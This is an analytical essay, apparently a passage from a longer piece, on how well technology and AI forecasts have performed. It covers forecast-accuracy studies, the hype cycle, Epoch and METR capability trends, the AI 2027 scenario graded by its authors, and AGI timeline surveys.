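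Language models easily meet the standard of wide use. As for measurable effects on work, output or science, workers report measurable time savings and mathematicians have new proofs, but most companies can't yet show higher profits.

### A normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered an explanation for this gap in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organizations. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, but the economy changes only with adoption. Adoption is slow because companies have to reorganize work, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and because errors in areas like medicine can kill people. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

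The main historical example is electricity. At first, factories replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned factories around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By May 2026, the share of working hours in the same national survey was 6.3 percent, at least 1.8 times as high. That is fast growth, but almost 94 percent of working time still didn't involve AI.

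Scott Alexander, who had worked on a scenario of much faster change, replied in 2025 that professionals such as doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots at work, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. On this view, slow institutions matter less because individuals can go around them. The worker surveys support him on how fast use spread but not on profit, perhaps because a worker who quietly saves two hours a week may keep that time.

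Another reply is that AI agents differ from electric motors, which couldn't rearrange the factory. An agent that can use the same email, files and software as an employee might fit into a company without a redesign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 when he predicted "drop-in" remote workers. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a company still has to decide what such a worker may do unsupervised and who is liable for its mistakes. Critics also point out that AI could speed up AI research once a few laboratories adopt it, however slowly everyone else does.

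For now the profit figures support Narayanan and Kapoor. But neither side should rely on working hours for much longer, because they measure the time people spend with AI, not the work it does. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent and then leaves it to work all day adds only ten minutes to the total.

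## How much can five cases prove?

On their own, five cases prove very little. Of the metaverse, blockchain, 6G, quantum computing and language models, only language models have already spread widely and changed how large numbers of people work. Any trait that they had and the others lacked can look like a predictor of success. A measure unrelated to success would still rank language models first one time in five, and someone who tries four such independent measures has a 59 percent chance that at least one of them does.

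Forecasters in 2022 could have used at least four measures: growth in computing power, benchmark scores, investment and early use. Computing power favored Bitcoin, investment favored crypto, and the other two favored language models. If all four measures had picked at random among the five cases, two or more would have picked language models about 18 percent of the time. The real chance of a fluke is higher, because people who already know the outcome choose how to define each measure. Early use, for example, favors language models only if one counts the users who kept coming back.

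The technologies also differ in kind. 6G is a standard, quantum computing is a branch of physics and engineering, and the metaverse was an idea for a product. Companies can agree to finish a standard by 2030, but agreement can't stop qubits from making errors or make people enjoy wearing headsets. Many of the forecasts also aren't due until 2030 or later, so a comparison made in 2026 can't include their results.

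### The technologies nobody listed

All five technologies were famous in 2022, so they aren't a fair sample. A comparison of the technologies that consultants talked about most would leave out messenger RNA vaccines, which went from their first authorization in December 2020 to billions of doses in about a year. It would also leave out the new weight-loss drugs that began coming out in 2021. In a 2024 survey by the health research group KFF, 12 percent of American adults said they had taken a drug of that type, for weight or for diabetes.

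Muehlhauser noticed that people who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list a few famous hits, and people who don't tend to list a few famous failures. A better method is to check every item on a list published in advance. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) did this for the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005. By about 2015, only four had yearly sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Seven, such as "enviromatics", were too vague for Funk to find sales figures. Eight technologies that the magazine never picked had passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion.

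Funk blames the magazine's reliance on university researchers, since many of its picks sound more like research fields than products. He argues that the big successes came when chips, memory and internet connections became cheap enough for new products, so forecasters should watch fast-improving components and ask what they will make possible.

His evidence for this has a hindsight problem too. He found the eight missed technologies in the business press after they had succeeded, and he didn't count products that better components made possible but hardly anyone bought. But he also named some technologies he thought were emerging this way in 2017, which gives his theory a fairer test. Ride sharing and mobile payments were on that list and have done well. The list also included virtual reality but left out language models.

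The verdict on a forecast also depends on when you check it. *Technology Review* picked natural language processing in 2001, and Funk put its market at $1 billion to $5 billion, well short of a breakthrough. Anthropic alone now takes in more than $15 billion a quarter. Funk considered whether it was too early to judge, but argued that forecasts more than 10 or 15 years ahead are little use for making decisions. That is reasonable, but it means the pick counted as a failure in 2015 even though it was a clear success by 2026.

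Even good expert panels can miss breakthroughs. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) describe 17 predictions that experts made in 2001 about Alzheimer's and heart disease. A new panel in 2017 judged 15 of them close to correct or at least right in direction, but the first panel had failed to predict three breakthroughs that had happened since.

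### Larger samples

Several researchers have scored large sets of older forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested which features of a forecast were associated with accuracy. Their sample was 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) did the same for forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, adding subjects such as population and the economy.

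*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) revisits 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) uses 1990s forecasts, including some by a novelist, of what armies would have by 2020.

| Study | Sample | What counted as success | Result |
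|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | The same rule | 33–36%, however far ahead |
| Albright | 100 innovations | Eight experts rated it, on average, as good and on time | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | Experts from a pool of ten judged the technology available | 76% on average |

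Much of the spread in the results comes from the rules for judging whether a forecast came true. Fye and Mullins allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length in either direction, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late and still count as correct. Under this rule, the AI researchers' 2016 forecast of when a machine would write good high-school essays would count as a failure, because ChatGPT arrived a year before the accepted range of 2023 to 2029.

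Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a tested working system, had put one on sale or was using one experimentally. This rule makes sense because armies often adopt new weapons only when a war makes them necessary. But it would also count a forecast of virtual offices where colleagues meet in headsets as true once Meta released its Workrooms app, even though Meta later closed the app for lack of a future. Kott and Perconti also ran the US Army's research laboratory, and their judges all worked for the Army, which would like to believe that long-range forecasts can guide its spending. They admit that they didn't count the technologies that nobody forecast, which is a bigger gap.

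The 30 percent rule produces some odd verdicts because it treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned Mullins's study, gives the example of a 1978 forecast that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was close, at 58.5 percent. But the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985, earlier than the rule's 3.6-year margin allowed, so the forecast failed under the rule. The foundation advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

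Mullins's comparison of methods needs the same caution. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time and expert opinions only 16 percent, but nearly all the expert opinions came from a single 1964 report. The trend forecasts came from three documents with success rates of 20, 43 and 68 percent, so success depended heavily on who extended the trend. Fye and colleagues made a more useful distinction, finding that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

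Mullins also found that forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18 percent, compared with 37 percent for technology. Market-size forecasts such as McKinsey's $5 trillion are forecasts about the economy, so this fits their poor record between 2019 and 2022. (More than half of the economic forecasts in the sample came from scenario exercises, which did badly on other subjects too.)

These success rates don't account for how hard the forecasts were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, largely because Caplan made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. Kahn and Wiener were bolder. Albright's panel gave good ratings to their forecasts that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes, and a poor rating to their forecast that humans would hibernate for months. Kahn and Wiener had written that they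 would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of such estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, treats this as their confidence level and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

The studies do agree that forecasts about computing and information technology did better than others. Albright found that about 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 percent. Kott and Perconti's average was 87 percent for technologies that gather or process information and 65 percent for weapons, armor and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, though they couldn't explain why from their data.

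A technology's field doesn't help to separate the five cases, because all of them, including the ones that disappointed, belong to computing or communications. Albright's explanation helps more. He suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily more capable and cheaper, and had only to assume that this would continue. The forecasters who did best on language models also worked from a measured trend. Albright published his idea 20 years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't have influenced him, though he did know how the 1967 forecasts had turned out.

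### Does the hype cycle hold?

Gartner's hype cycle is another way to judge a technology early. *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) describes it as a framework companies use in investment decisions to understand and forecast how young technologies mature. The paper reports that Gartner publishes about 100 of these charts a year, covering some 1,900 technologies.

According to *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025), the engineers Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer explained the curve in 2010 as the sum of a bell-shaped wave of excitement and an S-shaped curve of how well the technology works, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The table adds the two for three hypothetical technologies. Excitement is the same for all three, peaking at 100 in year 2, and usefulness levels off at 60 if it arrives at all.

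| Year | Matures early | Matures late | Never matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 116 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 85 | 42 | 41 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 53 | 0 |

Only the technology that matures late follows Gartner's path. The one that matures early settles down without a trough, and the one that fails never recovers. In year 4, when a client might want advice, the late technology scores 42 and the failure scores 41. Even if the model is right, a fall in expectations is almost no help in predicting whether a recovery will follow.

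The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts since 2000 and found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable hype cycle. Most of the important technologies adopted in those years hadn't appeared on the charts early. *The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover, which implies that only about half fall into it at all. Based on these figures, a forecaster should start with around a 40 percent chance that the metaverse will recover, before considering anything particular to it.

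Some technologies recover long after they seem to have failed. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that neural networks went through several rounds of enthusiasm and disappointment before their breakthrough in the 2010s. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, have a similar history. In 1996 a researcher wrote that companies ignoring them might be "committing commercial hara-kiri", and three years later he conceded that expectations had been too high. Agents are now among the main products of the AI industry. Anyone counting in 2005 would have listed both technologies as failures. The hype cycle's prediction that a technology will recover therefore can't be proved wrong unless it includes a date.

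A recovery in expectations might not mean that the technology has improved, either. Tomoya Akiyama, Yin Long and Yoshikuni Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can generate the hype cycle. Hashemi and colleagues had earlier built a simple model of how this could happen. In it, ten favorable opinions about a new gadget join a pool each week, and experts re-examine the 20 that have waited longest. They return any opinion that has waited less than ten weeks to the pool as if it were new, and discard any that has waited longer, because bad news has had time to accumulate.

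At first the pool is small, every opinion gets a quick check, and none leaves. The waits lengthen as the pool grows. With these numbers, the pool reaches 300 opinions in week 30, when the first stale ones come up for review and the experts start discarding 20 a week. By week 50 it has shrunk to 100, the waits are short again, and the pool starts growing, though the gadget hasn't changed.

### Cases that don't fit

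A signal is more convincing if people have looked for exceptions and not found them. Steep, measured progress was the signal that worked best for language models, but some technology forecasts failed despite such progress and others came true without it.

| | Spread fast | Spread slowly, or not yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Steep measured progress** | Language models | Personal genomics, quantum error correction |
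| **No steep measured progress** | Zoom, stablecoins | The metaverse |

The cost of sequencing one human genome fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,500 by late 2015, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. That is a more than 60,000-fold drop, compared with about 128-fold at the pace of Moore's law. *Technology Review* picked personal genomics in 2004, in the middle of this fall, yet Funk found that its market was still under $1 billion. Most healthy people would not know what to do with their genome. Sequencing has changed biology and let scientists track new variants of the Covid virus, but it has been a disappointment as a consumer product.

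Forecasters probably should have measured how often a genome led to better treatment, not how much it cost. This matches the lesson from Bitcoin's computing power. But anyone can explain away an exception like this once the result is known, so the argument defends the signal only if the forecaster wrote down the right measure beforehand.

Zoom is the opposite case. It had 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million the following April, counting a person once for each meeting. Video calling hadn't improved much in those four months, but a pandemic had closed offices. Zoom's revenue had more than doubled in the year before it went public in 2019, so a forecaster could have seen that customers liked the product, but no one could have predicted the pandemic by measuring the product.

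A signal with exceptions can still be useful if forecasters know how much weight to give it. They can start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that succeeded. For *Technology Review*'s picks it was 4 in 40, or odds of 1 to 9. They can then multiply those odds by the signal's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the signal is among successes as among failures. If steep progress is three times as common among successes, the odds become 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance. If it is ten times as common, the chance is 53 percent.

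Five technologies with one clear success are too few to show whether the ratio is one, three or ten. At *Technology Review*'s success rate, finding 30 successes would take about 300 technologies, and somebody would have to record the signal for each one before its outcome was known.

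## Have AI forecasts made since 2022 done better?

Forecasts of benchmark scores up to a year ahead have improved from badly wrong to roughly right. Forecasters still underestimated revenue by half, and most forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world aren't due yet.

These later forecasts are a fairer test of the signals than the five cases. The forecasters knew that benchmark trends had been informative for language models, but they made their predictions before knowing whether the trends would continue.

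### What people expected of 2025

The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
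|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing bugs in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
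| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median respondent expected the record FrontierMath score to rise twentyfold and was almost exactly right, whereas the Hypermind contestants of 2021 had predicted a quarter of the true score on an easier mathematics test. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24 percent, so anyone who answered in January had already seen more than half of the rise.

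The respondents' forecasts were too high for SWE-bench and too low for Cybench. Some who explained their Cybench forecasts said only that the test looked hard, and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

The revenue error was much larger. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August number for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. In Planned Obsolescence she judged herself somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

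The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but these forecasts don't show the skill that the benchmark forecasts do.

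Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected this later. Forecasting one year's benchmark scores accurately therefore doesn't show who is right about the long run, because people can agree on the scores but disagree on how much they matter.

### The trends that forecasters now extend

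Single benchmarks fill up quickly, so forecasters increasingly use two measures designed to last longer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores. If model A was tested only on an easy benchmark and model B only on a hard one, the scores of a third model tested on both make A and B comparable. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that not every model therefore has to be tested on every benchmark.

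In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, so the gain over the past year is about 20 points, if Epoch AI hasn't changed the scale since.

The 14-point trend is the result of a speed-up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. A forecast that extended the older trend from that month would now be about 17 points too low, or more than a year behind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted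 to. Three measures showed a speed-up, and two separate straight lines predicted those best.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the other measure. It pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

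*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that it has more recently doubled about every four months, or grown about eightfold a year.

But the measure is running out of long tasks, and METR calls its readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. At four months per doubling, that range covers about 15 months of progress. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For one of these tasks, models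 had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Models do better on tasks that a program can check, and developers train them most heavily on those. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

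### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario had done well, published a new one, *AI 2027*, with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65. Averaging the individual predictions gives 0.75, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. To its credit, the project chose the method that kept one topic from dominating, even though this made its forecasts look worse.

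The scenario forecast that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. The revenue forecast for the leading company, $18 billion a year, was close to the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI reached. OpenAI's valuation reached the forecast level about four months later than predicted.

The authors' grade for their forecast of METR's time horizon depends on whether it uses the graph they published with the scenario, which contained an error, or their corrected model. Progress was at 0.66 of the pace shown in the graph and 1.04 of the pace implied by the corrected model. The forecast as first published gets 0.66, though the corrected figure is more useful to anyone who wants to reuse the model.

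The scenario's forecasts for 2025 are *partly met*, and its main events are *not yet due*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Some of the scenario's figures for 2026 now look low. It forecast that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year.

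Two other records are mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions for the following year. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would match human professionals by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and four as open or too early to grade. The clear miss was the prediction that openly published models would fade.

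### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since 2025. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the panel forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

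Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would have meant doubling about every seven months, so the experts had in effect extended METR's old trend. But the median expert forecast that a model would reach eight hours in 2030, which implies doubling only about every 29 to 39 months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the old seven-month trend gives the autumn of 2027. An expert who expected the trend to hold for eight months and then slow to a quarter of its speed or less needed a reason, such as a shortage of chips or power.

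Mathematics moved even faster. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that AI had helped to produce. If the experts thought every year equally likely, they gave each year about a 4 percent chance. Events with a 4 percent chance do happen, but forecasters made the same kind of miss with MATH in 2022.

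### When the trend itself speeds up

In November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data. The estimate changes how useful any of these trends is for forecasting.

The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which covers hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. METR fitted one straight line up to October 2025 and another after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the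 Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

Other choices of method give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

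Few forecasters had expected this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't anticipated a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz himself wasn't surprised, and thinks progress is now several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

The table shows how the uncertainty affects a forecast for a hypothetical milestone that requires the Epoch index to rise 70 points from today. It applies METR's estimates for Anthropic to the public trend of 14 points a year. The result is only a rough guide because the two indexes differ.

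| Speed-up | Points a year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 5.0 | Late 2031 |
| 1.1 | 15.4 | 4.5 | Mid-2031 |
| 1.4 | 19.6 | 3.6 | Mid-2030 |
| 1.9 | 26.6 | 2.6 | Mid-2029 |
| 2.9 | 40.6 | 1.7 | August 2028 |

The choice among METR's methods therefore moves the date by almost three years. The dates in the table are also based on progress speeding up once and then staying steady. If better AI keeps speeding up AI research, so that the pace starts at 26.6 points a year and grows by 50% each year, the milestone arrives in September 2028 instead of mid-2029.

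The speed-up might also have been partly a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic made a large one-time gain by moving to its larger Mythos models, and that the slope then rose by a factor of 1.63. If the whole change were a single jump of 10 points, the old pace would resume and the milestone would arrive in early 2031. METR argues against a jump alone, but it has only about a year of data after the change, and so little data fits several explanations.

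Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. "Twice as fast" means something only if each point on the scale is an equal amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer is an equal change in temperature. Nobody has shown this for any measure of AI, so a speed-up may reflect the scale as much as the models. The objection is right, and it applies equally to claims, based on the same charts, that progress is steady or slowing.

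Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that benchmark trends are steep but doubts that they describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon on the original *AI 2027* path is more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

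Those ratios are less damaging to the forecasts when converted into time. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the benchmark trend will be of little use for predicting real work.

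### 2030 or 2050?

The institute's June report gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 2047 as the median superforecaster's. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91 percent of the company's staff who responded to a survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These dates are far apart, but the groups were asked different questions.

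The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The forecast was for the year when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. AGI by this definition has to succeed even in the occupation where AI is weakest, whereas a Nobel-level discovery needs only one great success in one field, at any cost.

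If AI had an even chance of mastering each of ten fields by 2030, independently of the others, it would have a 99.9 percent chance of mastering at least one and a 0.1 percent chance of mastering all ten. Real fields aren't independent, so the gap would be smaller, but someone could still expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI decades later without contradiction.

The year 2050 also depends on a condition. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and gave the dates only for the case where it does. In that case there is a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into 40 and 60 percent, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not is nearer 2057. (This treats the medians as one person's views, which is only approximately right.)

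Wording can't explain the whole disagreement. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply by 2030, which seems to include physical work, so they gave a much earlier date for a harder event. They were mostly young, had found the survey through an AI newsletter, and may have been more excited about AI than the institute's experts. Anthropic also asked American adults the Nobel question, and 39 percent expected such a discovery by 2030. Anthropic's staff know more than the public about what its models can do, but they also chose to work there, and many stand to gain if the company succeeds.

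Even a careful survey can include a bad question. One of the institute's surveys described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw* pointed out that respondents could not reject all three, so anyone who expected less than "slow" progress had to choose "slow". According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute also reported the answers as probabilities, although the question had not asked for them, and corrected the report after critics complained.

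### One forecast, step by step

If AI agents for office work disappoint their buyers over the next year and fall into the hype cycle's trough, how likely are they to recover and spread widely?

About 40 percent of technologies in the trough recover, on *The Economist*'s estimate. That is odds of 2 to 3.

Suppose agents keep improving steadily on measured tasks while buyers lose interest. If such improvement appears in 60 percent of recoveries and 15 percent of failures, the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 3 by 4 gives odds of 8 to 3 for recovery, a probability of 8/11, or about 73 percent.

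But nobody has measured those percentages, and I chose them only to illustrate the method. If steady improvement appears in 45 percent of recoveries and 30 percent of failures, the ratio is 1.5. The odds become 3 to 3, or 50 percent. The base rate is uncertain too:

| Base rate | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 69% | 86% |

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon are both rising, but they provide nearly the same evidence. Both test the same models, mostly on tasks a program can check, so when one rises the other usually does too, whether or not customers find the product useful. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 4 for each would count that evidence twice and reach odds of 32 to 3, or a 91 percent chance. The second ratio should measure only how much a rising time horizon adds once the index is known to be rising. If that ratio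 is 1.2, odds of 8 to 3 become 9.6 to 3, and the probability goes from 73 to 76 percent.

The calculation should also include discouraging evidence. The share of companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit has been flat. If that is half as common among technologies that recover as among those that fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the odds of recovery fall from 8 to 3 to 4 to 3, or 57 percent.
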